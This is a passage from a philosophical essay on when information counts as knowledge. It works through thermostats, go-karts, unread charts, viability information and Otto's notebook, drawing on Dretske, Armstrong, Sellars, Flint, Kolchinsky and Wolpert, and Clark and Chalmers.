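An important part of this is throwing information away. Dretske (1981) says in *Sensation and Perception* that a signal carries the information that s is F in *digital* form if it carries no more specific information about s, and in *analogue* form if it does. The sentence "the cup has coffee in it" carries that fact digitally. A photograph carries it in analogue form, because it can't show the coffee without also showing roughly how much there is and what the cup looks like.

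Dretske illustrated the step from one form to the other with a device for learner drivers. A speedometer registers 100 equally likely speeds, from 0 to 99 mph, and so carries about 6.6 bits. It feeds a converter that sounds one of four tones, for speeds of 0 to 14, 15 to 24, 25 to 49 and 50 to 99, roughly the ranges for the four gears. At 43 mph the converter sounds the third tone, which covers 25 of the 100 speeds and so carries log₂(100/25) = 2 bits. (The average over the four tones, which is the mutual information, is about 1.74 bits.) The converter loses most of the speedometer's information, but this lets it treat 43 mph and 32 mph as the same. He argued that recognising or classifying anything requires losing information in this way. For example, a program that recognises the letter A must ignore its size, typeface and angle.

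The converter classifies speeds, but Dretske didn't credit it with beliefs. It can't learn to sound a tone only between 30 and 35 mph, although the speedometer supplies the information it would need. A child learning to recognise daffodils can change how she sorts the information she already has. She may get more information from the flower than her short-sighted teacher does, but the teacher knows that it is a daffodil and she doesn't yet. Like the converter, a thermostat can't learn; it sorts temperatures into the same few classes until someone turns the dial.

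### How a state can be false

Since beliefs can be false, Dretske had to explain how a state that gets its content from information could misrepresent anything. He used a map as his model, on which blue ink means water because mapmakers use it to carry the information that a place has water. A patch of blue put there by mistake carries no such information, but it still means water. Dretske suggested that learning gives brain states a similar role. A teacher shows a child birds and other things, and corrects her until some state in her brain responds to the information that something is a bird. If an aeroplane later sets off the same state, the child falsely believes that she sees a bird.

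The philosopher Jerry Fodor pressed the objection that an aeroplane would probably have set off the state during the lessons too, if one had flown past. In that case the state always depended on whether there was a bird or an aeroplane, so the child's later response was correct. The teacher intended to teach her about birds, but this intention is not in the child's head, and Dretske wanted to explain content without relying on anyone's intentions.

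From his 1986 paper "Misrepresentation" onwards, Dretske relied more on *function*. A state with the function of indicating F still has that function when it fails, just as a broken fuel gauge is still a fuel gauge. An instrument gets its function from the people who make and use it. For a function that doesn't depend on people, Dretske turned to marine bacteria that contain tiny magnets. In the northern hemisphere the magnets steer the bacteria downwards, away from the oxygen near the surface, which is poisonous to them. If someone moves the bacteria to the southern hemisphere, the magnets steer them up into the oxygen and they die. One could say that the magnet misrepresents the direction of oxygen-free water, or that its function is only to indicate the direction of the magnetic field, in which case it works perfectly even though the bacterium dies. Both descriptions explain equally well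 how the magnets helped earlier bacteria to survive.

Dretske thought the choice becomes less arbitrary in an animal that can detect the same thing in several ways and learn new ones. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), he argued that learning can give an internal state control over an animal's movements because of what the state indicates. A thermostat's metal strip also controls the furnace because of what it indicates, but it took an engineer to notice that the strip bends with temperature and to wire it to the furnace.

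Ruth Millikan instead derived functions from evolutionary history. Oliveira explains in *Externalism About Knowledge* that she held that a mechanism has the function of producing true beliefs if doing so helped the species survive, and that knowledge is a true belief produced by such a mechanism when it works properly. Any appeal to history has trouble with "Swampman", an imaginary creature that forms by chance and is physically just like an adult human. It has no history of evolution or learning, so its states would have no functions, even though it would talk and act like anyone else. Someone who finds this incredible will doubt that history is what separates a belief from a thermometer reading.

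### People as thermometers

The Australian philosopher David Armstrong used the thermometer to explain human knowledge. In *Belief, Truth and Knowledge* (1973), he compared beliefs that people don't infer from other beliefs, such as that a cup is on the table, with thermometer readings. A false belief is like a wrong reading, a belief that is true by luck is like a correct reading on a faulty thermometer, and knowledge is like a reading on a good thermometer. Someone has non-inferential knowledge that p if the belief is true and, given something about the person and their circumstances, it is a law of nature that anyone like that who believes p is right. They don't have to know about this law, any more than a good thermometer needs a second thermometer to check it.

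Even a good thermometer is reliable only under some conditions, and whether we count it as reliable can depend on how we describe them. A thermometer stuck at 20°C is always right in a room that the air conditioning keeps at exactly 20°C. Oliveira describes a similar problem for theories that assess the process behind a belief. Any process belongs to many types, some much more reliable than others. Robert Nozick's 1981 theory excludes the stuck thermometer by requiring that someone who knows that p wouldn't have believed it if p had been false. This condition, like Armstrong's, concerns how the belief relates to the fact and doesn't require the believer to be aware of the relation.

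### A thermostat with three beliefs

So far, instruments have not counted as knowing anything because they have no beliefs. John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", thought that some instruments do have beliefs. Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) quotes a passage in which Searle remembered asking McCarthy what his thermostat believed. McCarthy answered that it had three beliefs, namely that the room was too hot, that it was too cold, and that the temperature was just right. Searle said he admired McCarthy's courage, and gave the answer as his favourite exaggerated claim about computers.

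McCarthy's view was more careful than the anecdote suggests. *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (McCarthy, 1979) says it is legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine when this expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. Even someone with a program's full listing may be unable to observe its current state, or may find that a simulation would take a billion times too long. It may be easier to predict what the program will do, or to correct a fault in it, by asking what it believes and wants.

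He gave criteria for judging a whole set of beliefs that someone proposes to ascribe to a machine, rather than defining belief by what the machine is made of or what it does. The beliefs should be fairly consistent, include some of their own obvious consequences and change in a reasonable way as new observations come in. Together, the beliefs and the machine's goals should account for what it does. The set should contain no more beliefs than necessary, so a stone that doesn't change or behave gets none.

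McCarthy then applied these criteria to a thermostat that turns the heat on when the room is a degree below the setting, turns it off when the room is a degree above, and otherwise leaves it as it is. Depending on the thermostat's state, he ascribed to it the belief that "the room is too cold", "the room is too hot" or "the room is OK". He also ascribed to it the goal that the room should be OK. In his account, it has no opinion about the weather or even about whether the heat is on, has no beliefs about its own beliefs, and does not need to understand the concept "too cold". He conceded that engineers can understand a thermostat well without ascribing beliefs or goals to it, and that he included the example partly as a provocation. A modest advantage of the ascription is that it fits all thermostats, however they measure the temperature.

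Ascribing beliefs to a thermostat can also help with repairs. When the upstairs of McCarthy's house got too hot, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that the rooms were cold, or the furnace thermostat that the water was. Neither thermostat was mistaken. A valve had stuck, and a controller was failing to shut off the hot water. McCarthy saw no reason to say that the system knew it had failed.

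If McCarthy is right about belief and Armstrong is right about knowledge, it is hard to deny that a working thermostat knows when the room is too cold. McCarthy was willing to say this even of a thermostat whose wires to the furnace have been cut, because saying it would help with the repair. He justified it by describing the device as a broken temperature control system rather than as a collection of parts. That description, like Dretske's appeal to function, depends on what the device is for.

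But a thermostat doesn't necessarily have beliefs just because it is useful to describe it that way. If someone puts a lamp under the thermostat and the heating goes off in a cold room, the owner may say that the thermostat falsely believes the room is hot. One could equally say that it correctly registers the temperature of its own metal strip, as the bacterium's magnet correctly registers the direction of the magnetic field. Only the owner's interest in the room favours the first description. McCarthy doubted that two very different ascriptions would both satisfy his criteria for any system of practical interest, and he may be right about a program with thousands of related states. But a device with only three states gives us very little basis for choosing between the two descriptions.

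### A place among reasons

Other philosophers reject the comparison between people and thermometers. The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars considered a "thermometer view" of observation in *Does Empirical Knowledge Have a Foundation?* (1956), long before Armstrong defended his own. On this view, someone who says "This is green" expresses knowledge if they tend to say it when, and only when, they are looking at a green object in standard conditions. Sellars thought that such a theory had to meet two requirements. First, a report needs authority, which it might get from reliability, since other people can infer from the report that something green is there. Second, the person who makes the report must recognise its authority, which means knowing that their saying "This is green" is a reliable sign of something green. Sellars considered this second requirement decisive.

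A thermometer can't meet this requirement, and neither can a parrot that has learned to squawk "That's red" at red things. For Sellars, saying that someone knows something does more than describe their state. It places them in what he called the *logical space of reasons*, where people justify what they say. He also held that nobody can have the concept of green without having many other concepts, including those needed to tell whether the light is good enough to judge a colour.

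His demand threatens to start a regress. It requires Jones to know that his colour reports are reliable before he can know by looking that something is green. Presumably he learned that they are reliable by noticing, on many occasions, that he had said "green" and the thing was green. But to know on any of those occasions that the thing was green, he would already have had to know that his reports were reliable, which would have required earlier observations, and so on. The regress looks vicious because no observation could give Jones knowledge unless an earlier one had already done so.

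Sellars answered that Jones must now know about the earlier occasions, but needn't have known about them at the time. As a child he acquired the habit of saying "green" when he saw green things. Once he has the necessary concepts, he can remember these occasions and cite them as evidence that he is reliable. His early remarks sounded like his later reports but didn't express knowledge, so they required no prior knowledge. Similarly, someone can remember a noise on the stairs and realise only the next morning that it was a burglar.

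The answer deals with the regress into the past, but it leaves a question about the present. Jones's knowledge that something is green depends on his knowledge that he is reliable, which depends on his memories, and presumably he needs some reason to trust those too. Sellars accepted that observations and general beliefs support each other. He thought that empirical knowledge is rational because people can correct any part of it, though not all of it at once. A foundationalist would still want to know why mutual support is enough. Another serious drawback of the view is that it implies that a toddler who reliably picks out the green cup doesn't yet know that it is green.

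Robert Brandom, who developed Sellars's approach, describes it as having two layers. The first is the ability to respond reliably and differently to different things, which parrots and machines both have. He doesn't think it matters here whether the responder is conscious. The second layer is what makes a response a claim, and the parrot lacks it because making the right noise doesn't commit it to anything. Someone who says a thing is red is also committed to its being coloured, can't consistently call it green, and can use the claim as a reason for something else.

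However, Brandom relaxed Sellars's requirement that people know they are reliable. *Insights and Blindspots of Reliabilism* (2009), a reading group's outline of one of his chapters, includes the point that a reliably formed true belief can be knowledge even if the believer can't justify it. His example is an expert on Central American pottery who can tell Toltec fragments from Aztec ones by looking, but doesn't trust herself until laboratory tests confirm the result. Her colleagues, who have noticed that she is nearly always right, can credit her with knowledge before the tests come back. They treat her opinion as a good reason for their own, so its standing as a reason depends partly on other people. This avoids the regress because she can know something without first knowing that she is reliable. But she must still understand what she is claiming, so the change doesn't give the thermometer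 knowledge.

### Mr Truetemp

The disagreement about reliability is easier to see in someone who certainly has beliefs. In his textbook *Theory of Knowledge* (1990), the philosopher Keith Lehrer imagined a Mr Truetemp, whose surgeon has secretly implanted a tiny device in his head. The device measures the temperature accurately and causes him to have correct thoughts about it. Truetemp has no idea why he thinks about the temperature so often, and he never checks his thoughts against a thermometer. He thinks it is 104 degrees, and it is. Lehrer held that Truetemp has correct information but doesn't know that it is 104 degrees, because he has no idea that his thought is correct.

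Truetemp seems to satisfy Armstrong's condition, and the information about the temperature causes his belief, as Dretske required. Sellars would agree with Lehrer, since Truetemp doesn't recognise the authority of his own thoughts. Brandom's position is less obvious, because the surgeon knows about the implant and could rely on Truetemp's opinion, much as the archaeologists rely on their colleague.

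Some reliabilists can deny that Truetemp knows. Alvin Goldman's 1979 version, which Oliveira quotes, adds that the believer must not have had another reliable process available that would have led them to give up the belief. Truetemp could have reflected that exact temperatures don't normally come into people's heads, and this might well have made him doubt the thought. Sanford Goldberg suggests that the process must also be one that members of our species can be expected to rely on, which would favour eyesight over a secret implant. Both proposals explain why the case seems peculiar, but neither requires the believer to have verified their own reliability.

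Weinberg, Nichols and Stich (2001) gave American undergraduates a version of the case in which a falling rock has rewired Charles's brain so that he is always right about the temperature, although he doesn't know this. About two-thirds of the students with a Western background and nearly nine in ten of those with an East Asian background said that he only believed it was 71 degrees and didn't really know it. Few East Asian students took part, and a later attempt to replicate the study found no difference between the groups.

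Swain, Alexander and Weinberg (2008) found that the answer also depended on what people had read beforehand. Participants were more willing to say that the man with the accurate temperature beliefs knew the temperature if they had just read about someone who guessed the result of a coin toss from a special feeling, and less willing if they had just read about someone with good scientific evidence. Jennifer Wright (2010) found the same order effect, but judgements about clearer cases stayed stable and people were more confident about them. So most people seem inclined to agree with Lehrer, but not firmly enough for the case to count heavily against Armstrong.

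The two sides come closer to agreeing if Truetemp buys a thermometer and finds, every day for a month, that his thoughts match it. He now has evidence that he is reliable, so Lehrer and Sellars could agree that he knows the temperature the next time it comes to mind, even though the implant works as before. Armstrong would say that Truetemp learned something about himself from the month of checking, but that he had known the temperature all along.

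## A data recorder and a map that nobody reads

A thermostat acts on the information it carries, so perhaps information becomes knowledge when a system uses it. A *use test* is any test that counts information as knowledge only if removing or changing it would change what the system does or how it fares. Such a test explains why the rock in Flint's shipping container knows nothing, and it doesn't require a system to give reasons or to know that it is reliable. It also excludes a device that records everything and acts on none of it. But it seems to exclude an accurate map that nobody reads, which many people would say contains knowledge.

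### Three go-karts

Flint turned this idea into a physical test in a later post in his series, *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*. He started from the observation that knowledge commits whoever has it to a particular view of the world. For example, suppose a computer has to send a message to a satellite and has only enough power to transmit once. At first, its chance of success is about the same wherever the satellite is. As it combines noisy radio observations into an estimate of the satellite's position, its chances rise if the satellite is there and fall if it is elsewhere. Similarly, a person who grew up without technology and then learns to use a search engine gets much better at finding food, housing and health care, but would now do badly in a world where search engines gave false information.

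The test uses go-karts. The planning kart uses a camera to estimate the shape of each turn and steers accordingly. As it enters a right turn, we freeze the world, replace the right turn with a left one, and let the kart continue. It takes the left turn badly because its plan is still for a right turn, and it needs several more observations to detect the change. It would have done better if it had approached the left turn normally. The bumping kart drives straight until it hits a wall, makes a small correction and carries on. After the switch, it does exactly what it would have done anyway.

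More generally, Flint proposed moving a system from its own environment e to many similar environments e′. We then compare how well it does in each with how well it would have done there from the start. The system has accumulated knowledge of e to the extent that

(performance in e′ from the start) − (performance after a move from e to e′)

is positive on average. Suppose we score each turn out of 10. If the planning kart normally gets 9 for a left turn but only 4 after the switch, the difference is 5. If the bumping kart gets 3 either way, the difference is 0.

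The recording kart also bumps along the walls, but it saves all the readings from its various sensors to a hard drive. It may carry more information about the course than the planning kart. It still scores 0 on Flint's test because nothing that steers the kart reads the drive, so the switch makes no difference to its driving. Flint thought this matched our intuitions about which kart knows more.

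With only these two turns, the test also distinguishes a true model from a false one, which mutual information can't do. If the planning kart had modeled the right turn as a left turn, it would be ready for the left turn after the switch and get about 9, so the difference would be about 0. But if the other environments included many kinds of turn, a kart with a false model would do badly after moving to most of them, and the test would count its false model as knowledge.

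A system can also be committed to one environment for reasons unrelated to knowledge. Suppose a kart has driven a right-handed course for so long that the tyres on one side are worn and it slides off left turns. It does worse on a left-handed course than a kart that has always driven there, so the test implies that its tyres have accumulated knowledge. Flint would need a way to exclude worn tyres. He couldn't simply say that tyres don't represent anything, because he hoped to recognise knowledge without first finding representations.

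### The chart on the sunken ship

In Flint's own counterexample, a ship sails along a coast while those on board draw an accurate chart of it. The ship later sinks, and nobody else ever sees the chart. No action depends on the chart, so by Flint's test it is not knowledge. Yet anyone aboard could have watched an accurate chart being drawn, and Flint found it strange to deny that this was knowledge merely because nobody later used it.

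The people on board make the example harder to judge. People who survey a coast usually come to know it, so there was probably some knowledge on the ship whether or not the chart counts as knowledge. The intuition that the ship contained knowledge may be weaker if we imagine a machine drew the chart on an empty ship.

One commenter argued that either both the chart and the recording kart contain knowledge or neither does. If we took the hard drive out of the kart, we would find accurate readings on it, and denying that these were knowledge because nobody had used them would be as strange as denying it of the chart. The commenter thought that "containing knowledge" could refer either to what a place holds, whether or not any agent can get at it, or to how easily a given agent could extract it. The chart and the drive both contain knowledge in the first sense, but the chart contains more in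 the second, because a navigator can use it straight away, whereas someone with the drive would have to work out the shape of the course from the readings.

This objection seems correct. The extra computation is a real difference between the chart and the drive, but Flint's test doesn't measure it, since nobody uses either of them. Another commenter explained that the chart seems special because we expect maps to be legible to the agents around them, so we count a map as knowledge before we have seen anyone use it. On this view, we couldn't tell from the chart's atoms alone that it was knowledge, because we would also need to know who might read it.

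A further proposal was to define knowledge relative to an agent. Knowledge about a coastline accumulates in a piece of parchment, accessibly for a navigator, to the extent that the navigator can adjust their behaviour to the coastline by looking at the parchment and not at the coast. To say when a navigator is actually using the parchment, the commenter gave four conditions:

1. Changing the parchment would change how the navigator steers.
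2. Without it, the navigator would reach the destination from fewer starting conditions.
3. With it, seeing the coast as well would not help much.
4. Without it, seeing the coast would help a lot.

The third and fourth conditions are supposed to ensure that the parchment helps because it provides information about the coast. If it were just a lucky charm that kept the navigator calm, seeing the coast would still help a lot.

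The unread chart doesn't meet these conditions, so the commenter suggested that it contains knowledge if a small change, such as moving it to the navigator's ship, would lead the navigator to use it. But the commenter noticed that a navigator on the other side of the world wouldn't use the chart even if they had it, because they have no reason to sail along that coast. Making them use it would mean changing their goals, which is not a small change. The commenter left the definition unfinished.

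Another commenter's economic model may avoid this problem. A medieval smith, for example, can choose an action for each possible composition of the iron, but if he can't distinguish two compositions, he must choose the same action for both. A piece of paper with a different symbol for each composition removes that restriction. Similarly, the chart would allow a navigator to choose different courses for different coastlines, even if he has no wish to go there. This is still a test of use, but it only requires that the use be possible.

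If knowledge is defined relative to an agent, the chart can count as containing knowledge, but what else counts depends on the agent's abilities. Someone with perfect instruments and unlimited time could steer by the traces on a rock, so the rock would count too. The definition also describes what a store of information could do for a reader. A good chart can give a navigator knowledge of the coast, and it can be natural to say that the chart "contains" this knowledge, but it doesn't follow that the chart knows where the coast is.

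### The computation barrier

The recording kart would presumably know more about the course if it worked out the shape of the turns from its readings. But, as with the labels a reader attaches to a rock, nothing a program computes from the readings alone can carry more information about the course than the readings do.

Suppose a turn is equally likely to go left or right, and the kart takes three independent readings of its direction, each of which is right 90% of the time. Together, the readings carry about 0.86 bits about the direction. A program then replaces them with the direction that at least two of them gave. This answer is right 97.2% of the time and carries about 0.82 bits. A driver needs this answer, but it carries less information than the readings because it doesn't show whether they were unanimous.

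Flint called this difficulty the "knowledge computation barrier" when discussing *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017), in which the physicist David Wolpert defines devices that infer facts about the universe they are in. If two systems record the same data and only one builds a model from it, the difference between them is purely computational. Under a definition of knowledge that is insensitive to computation, either both systems have knowledge or neither does, and Flint thought both results were wrong. If the system that built the model then discards its data, a count of bits will usually imply that it has lost knowledge.

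A detective who has all the clues on Monday and works out who did it on Tuesday has learned something by thinking, without receiving new evidence. That kind of learning would be very hard to describe on the view that both systems have knowledge and the model merely makes it easier to use.

The barrier also depends on what counts as an informational measure. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, point out that the standard measures assume an observer with unlimited computing power. AlphaZero learned to play games at a superhuman level from only their rules and a learning algorithm, both of which are short. By the standard measures, the resulting large network contains almost no information beyond the rules and the algorithm, because an observer with unlimited computing power could work out the whole network from them.

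*Epiplexity* is a proposed measure of the structure in data that an observer with limited computing power could learn, excluding the part that the observer must treat as random. A photograph with randomly shuffled pixels is hard to predict but has almost nothing in it to learn, so its epiplexity is low. Unlike mutual information, epiplexity can increase through computation alone. For example, the simple rules of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off, produce patterns that move and collide in regular ways. A limited observer can learn about these patterns instead of calculating every cell.

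So an informational measure can be sensitive to computation if it takes account of who is doing the computing. But we can't use such a measure to determine whether the recording kart knows anything. Its hard drive may be full of structure that a limited observer could learn, even though the kart has learned none of it. Epiplexity also doesn't depend on whether the structure is relevant to any particular task, as Finzi and colleagues say.

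### Information that a system needs to survive

Flint measured use by performance, which requires someone to decide what counts as driving well. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, tried to avoid choosing a goal for each system by asking only whether information helps the system continue to exist. They call such information "semantic information", but Floridi uses that phrase for true, meaningful content, so *viability information* is a clearer name.

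Their method begins by dividing the world into a system X and its surroundings Y, and choosing a period of time from 0 to τ. A probability distribution p(x₀,y₀) describes which states of the system and surroundings tend to go together at the start. A viability function then measures how well the system persists. They use the negative of the system's entropy at the end of the period:

V = −H(X_τ)

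Living things occupy a tiny fraction of the states their atoms could be in. By one estimate, only about one in 2<sup>46,000,000</sup> arrangements of an *E. coli* bacterium's atoms makes a living bacterium. A system with very high entropy is therefore unlikely to be in one of the few states that keep it alive.

The next step is to scramble the correlation between the system and its surroundings. We replace the original distribution with

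p(x₀)p(y₀)

which leaves each state of the system and each state of the surroundings as common as before, but removes any connection between them. The value of the information is the amount of viability that this costs:

ΔV = V(original) − V(scrambled)

If we swap rocks between fields, they are no more likely to crumble into dust within a year, so their information has almost no value to them. Hurricanes need energy flowing from warm sea to cold air. If we move them to other places with warm sea and cold air, they will be in much the same condition an hour later. But if we move birds that have hidden food for the winter to random forests, they can't find their food, and more of them die within the year.

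This gives the total value of the information but doesn't show which part of it matters. Suppose an animal has 1 bit of information about which of two places contains its food, and 1,000 bits about things that make no difference to its survival. To find the useful bit, Kolchinsky and Wolpert consider every way of scrambling only some of the information. A function φ sorts the states of the surroundings into groups, and the scrambled system can no longer tell apart the states within a group:

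p̂(x₀|y₀) = p(x₀|φ(y₀))

The viability information is the smallest amount of mutual information that any such grouping preserves without changing the system's viability. In the example, it is 1 bit out of 1,001. A state of the system is about the states of the surroundings that remain correlated with it under the grouping that achieves this minimum.

### The agent that looks for food

They illustrate this with a simulated agent in a row of five locations. Food is equally likely to be in any of them. The agent starts in location 3 with a "target", an internal record of where the food is, and at first this record is always right. It moves towards the target and eats the food as soon as it gets within one location of it. If it doesn't eat within five steps, it dies, which the model represents as a state with 100 bits of entropy, since there are many more ways to be dead than alive.

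The agent begins with log₂5, or about 2.32 bits, of information about the food. But if the food is in location 2, 3 or 4, the agent can eat it at once, so it doesn't need to know which of the three it is. The best grouping puts these locations together and keeps locations 1 and 5 separate. The three groups have probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, so the viability information is

2 × 0.2 × log₂(1/0.2) + 0.6 × log₂(1/0.6) ≈ 0.93 + 0.44 ≈ 1.37 bits.

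The other 0.95 bits are accurate but useless to the agent. If we scramble all the information, the agent heads for a random target and misses the food in 6 of the 25 equally likely combinations of food and target, such as food in location 1 and target in location 4. This lowers viability by about 22.1 bits. Kolchinsky and Wolpert compare this with the minimum work physically required to acquire 2.32 bits, and conclude that the benefit of the information is about 9.5 times that minimum.

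In another version, the agent moves away from its target. It still has 2.32 bits of information and 1.37 bits of viability information, but the information now has a value of −13.7 bits, because the agent would live longer without it. They treat negative value as a kind of misrepresentation. This seems wrong, because the second agent records the food's location as accurately as the first but uses the record badly. Similarly, a correct map is still correct when someone reads it and deliberately walks in the wrong direction.

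*Meaning = Information + Evolution* (Rovelli, 2016), which draws on an earlier presentation of the same model, gives a better account of error. A bacterium has one internal state that makes it swim left and another that makes it swim right. The correlation between these states and the location of food helps it survive, so the state that sends it right means that there is food on the right. If the bacterium is in this state when the food is on the left, its information is false, even though the correlation is useful overall.

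### Does the recorder have any?

Suppose we have 100 recording karts, each with a record of a different course, and we apply the test by shuffling the records among them. The karts bump along as before and last just as long, so the viability information on their drives is zero, however many terabytes they hold.

If we shuffle the planning karts' models of the turns ahead, the karts will crash. The models contain viability information if crashes destroy karts. But if the karts have thick bumpers, they will drive badly and survive, so their models contain no viability information even though they pass Flint's test.

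The bumping kart shows the opposite result. Kolchinsky and Wolpert also have a measure for information that a system picks up along the way, which uses

I(Y_t; X_{t+1} | X_t)

or the information that the surroundings at one moment provide about the system's next state, beyond what its present state already provides. Suppose that the bumping kart could no longer detect walls and pushed against the first one until its motor burned out. Its contact with walls would then provide viability information, though Flint's test says that it has accumulated no knowledge. A thermostat has little or none, because it lasts about as long in a freezing house as in a warm one. The people in the house would suffer, so one could find viability information by treating them and the thermostat as a single system.

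The test partly overcomes the computation barrier because it depends on what a system goes on to do. A kart gets credit for its data if it builds a model from it and avoids a fatal crash, but not if it never analyses the data. *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (Wolpert and Korbel, 2025) discusses a related "value of computation" for natural systems such as brains and cells, which depends on how much computing improves the system's ability to stay viable. But suppose a kart has only raw data and will turn it into a model before the next corner. Shuffling the data now would be as harmful as shuffling the model later, so the test can't distinguish data from a model if the system will process the data in time.

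Other simulations suggest that the distinction between useful and useless bits applies beyond the model with five locations and one piece of food. *Semantic Information in a model of Resource Gathering Agents* (2023) describes a simulated forager with a noisy sensor. As the noise increases, the forager loses information about its surroundings, but up to a point this doesn't affect its ability to survive. Bartlett, Eckford and colleagues (2025), in *The Physics of Life*, report similar thresholds in a model of a planet whose living things help regulate its climate, and suggest laboratory tests with synthetic cells. These results show that researchers can calculate the measure in simple models, but not that it measures knowledge.

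### What survival leaves out

One problem is that the result depends on choices the system doesn't make. Kolchinsky and Wolpert say that the scientist chooses the viability function, the boundary of the system, the starting distribution and the length of time. For people, they suggest anywhere from a tenth of a second to a hundred years. They also admit that low entropy isn't quite the same as continuing to exist, since a human who somehow turned into a rhinoceros would still have low entropy. Bartlett and colleagues, who include Kolchinsky, say instead that viability emerges from how the system and its surroundings behave, without an outsider imposing it. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's 2018 paper said only that this might be possible in principle. Until someone shows how to do it for a real organism, the 2018 description of viability as the scientist's choice seems more accurate.

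The measure may still be less arbitrary than a goal that a scientist picks for one system. Entropy is defined for rocks and galaxies as well as for people, and almost any goal requires a system to survive long enough to pursue it. Researchers can also search for the boundaries and periods at which viability information is greatest, and Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest that this search might identify agents automatically.

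A more serious problem is that much knowledge has nothing to do with survival. Someone who knows the plot of every Verdi opera would live just as long without knowing any of them. A person on hunger strike knows where the kitchen is, but isn't using that knowledge to stay alive.

Rovelli anticipated this with the example of reading a newspaper, which is unlikely to help him or his genes survive. In his account, information is directly meaningful if erasing it would change an organism's chances of survival. It is indirectly meaningful if losing it would make the organism less likely to acquire other information that could matter, perhaps in a different situation. Similarly, it doesn't matter which way a bacterium swims when there is plenty of food on both sides, but the ability to detect food could save it at another time. Rovelli thought the concerns of creatures with brains, language and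 societies could develop from this starting point.

This deals with the hunger striker, who may need the kitchen later, but it also makes the test much easier to pass. If information only has to be able to matter in some other situation, the data on the recorder might qualify too, because an engineer could one day connect the drive to the steering. Rovelli claimed only to have found the first link between physics and meaning, and for that purpose his definition doesn't have to separate knowledge from everything else.

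Use tests also have trouble with redundant information. Suppose a bird remembers two caches of food and can visit only one before winter ends. We can erase either memory without harming the bird, provided that we leave the other. Kolchinsky and Wolpert say that in such cases there may be more than one way to preserve the necessary information. This gives a sensible total, but it doesn't settle which memory is meaningful, even though the bird presumably knows where both caches are.

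### What earlier charts did

Ruth Millikan's account replaces present usefulness with past usefulness. In *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), she held that what a state represents depends on the conditions under which such states helped the systems that used them to do their job. A frog snaps at small black spots because spots were often flies, and eating flies helped its ancestors survive. Her account also covers things that nobody uses, because something can have a function without ever performing it. Most sperm never fertilise an egg, but that is still their function. The sunken chart has the function of guiding ships because people kept making charts after earlier ones had guided ships. But people also keep fitting data recorders to aircraft because investigators have learned from earlier ones, so the unread recorder has a function too. Kolchinsky and Wolpert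 rejected this kind of account for their purposes because it depends on history and applies only to systems that have undergone selection. Their bird has viability information even if it came into existence yesterday with no history of selection, like Swampman. On Millikan's account, a bird's memory can still represent where it hid its food after the food has rotted and the memory no longer helps it.

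### Knowledge without anyone who knows

Karl Popper thought it was a mistake to look for a user at all. In a 1967 lecture, "Epistemology Without a Knowing Subject", he distinguished physical objects (World 1), mental states (World 2), and theories, problems and arguments (World 3). He placed knowledge in the ordinary sense in World 2 and scientific knowledge in World 3, where it doesn't depend on anyone's believing it. He held that a book of logarithms printed by a computer would contain objective knowledge even if nobody ever opened it.

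He supported this with two thought experiments. In the first, all our machines and tools disappear, along with our memories of how to use them, but the libraries survive and we can still learn from books. Civilisation might recover after much suffering. In the second, the libraries disappear as well, and recovery takes thousands of years. Popper concluded that the contents of libraries are real and important, independently of what is in anyone's head.

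In both cases, however, there are people who can learn from books. The comparison shows that libraries are very valuable to such people, and someone who thinks that only people know things can accept that. If the books survived and every possible reader died, there would be no recovery either. Popper replied in advance that a book is a book because someone could understand it, even if nobody ever does. But this reply is close to the proposal that made knowledge relative to a possible reader, and it describes the book's content rather than anything the book knows. Popper's World 3 also includes false theories, so "objective knowledge" in his sense can't be knowledge as most epistemologists understand it.

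The physicist David Deutsch, strongly influenced by Popper, gives knowledge a more physical definition. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he treats it as information that, once it has a suitable physical form and environment, tends to keep itself in existence, while most variants don't. A gene that helps an animal digest its food gets copied because of what it does, and a random change to it usually disappears. Hall adds in the post *Knowledge Creation* that explanations always need a physical form. Most numbers will never be written down, but even an explanation of a fictional world has to exist in a brain, a book or something similar.

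The sunken chart does fairly well by this test. If it had been in a harbour, navigators would have relied on it and copied it. A variant that put the reef in the wrong place would have sent ships onto the rocks, sometimes with the chart on board, and people would have stopped copying it. A pattern of scratches on a rock may last far longer, but not because of the pattern, since a different one would have lasted just as well.

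However, information can cause itself to persist without being true. A chain letter that threatens bad luck to anyone who fails to pass it on may survive for decades. In Deutsch's sense, the letter contains knowledge of how to make people copy it, but nobody who believes the threat knows that it is true. His definition captures something that useful genes and good charts have in common, but it separates knowledge from the truth of what the information says.

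### Otto's notebook

Andy Clark and David Chalmers accepted that beliefs need a believer, but argued that the believer can store them outside the head. In "The Extended Mind" (1998), Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address in his notebook, and goes too. Clark and Chalmers held that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked it up, just as Inga believed it before she recalled it, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her.

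They counted information a person could look up as a belief only under certain conditions, which Otto's notebook meets. He always has it with him, can consult it easily and trusts what it says without checking. He also accepted the entry in the past, although they were less sure that this was necessary. Neither the chart on the seabed nor the recorder's drive meets any of these conditions. Unlike them, the notebook passes a use test, because if someone changed the entry to 51st Street, Otto would go there. If his original entry is a belief that is true and not merely lucky, he knows where the museum is even while the notebook is shut.

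A natural response is that Otto believes only that the address is in his notebook, and doesn't believe that the museum is on 53rd Street until he has looked. Clark and Chalmers answered that we could equally say Inga believes only that the address is in her memory. Nobody describes Inga this way, and they thought that describing Otto this way would needlessly complicate the explanation of his behaviour too.

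Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa raised a different objection in "The Bounds of Cognition" (2001). They held that a mental state must have a meaning that doesn't depend on convention, but the ink in the notebook means something only because of how people use English words and numerals. Clark later replied that people can do some of their thinking with conventional symbols, for example by picturing a Venn diagram. Adams and Aizawa could answer that other states in the brain give the pictured diagram its meaning, and the same might be true of the notebook when Otto reads it. Even if Clark is right, the believer is Otto together with his notebook. If Otto dies and the notebook ends up in a drawer, it will still contain the right address, but it will be in the same position as the chart.

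## A processor whose state settles a fact

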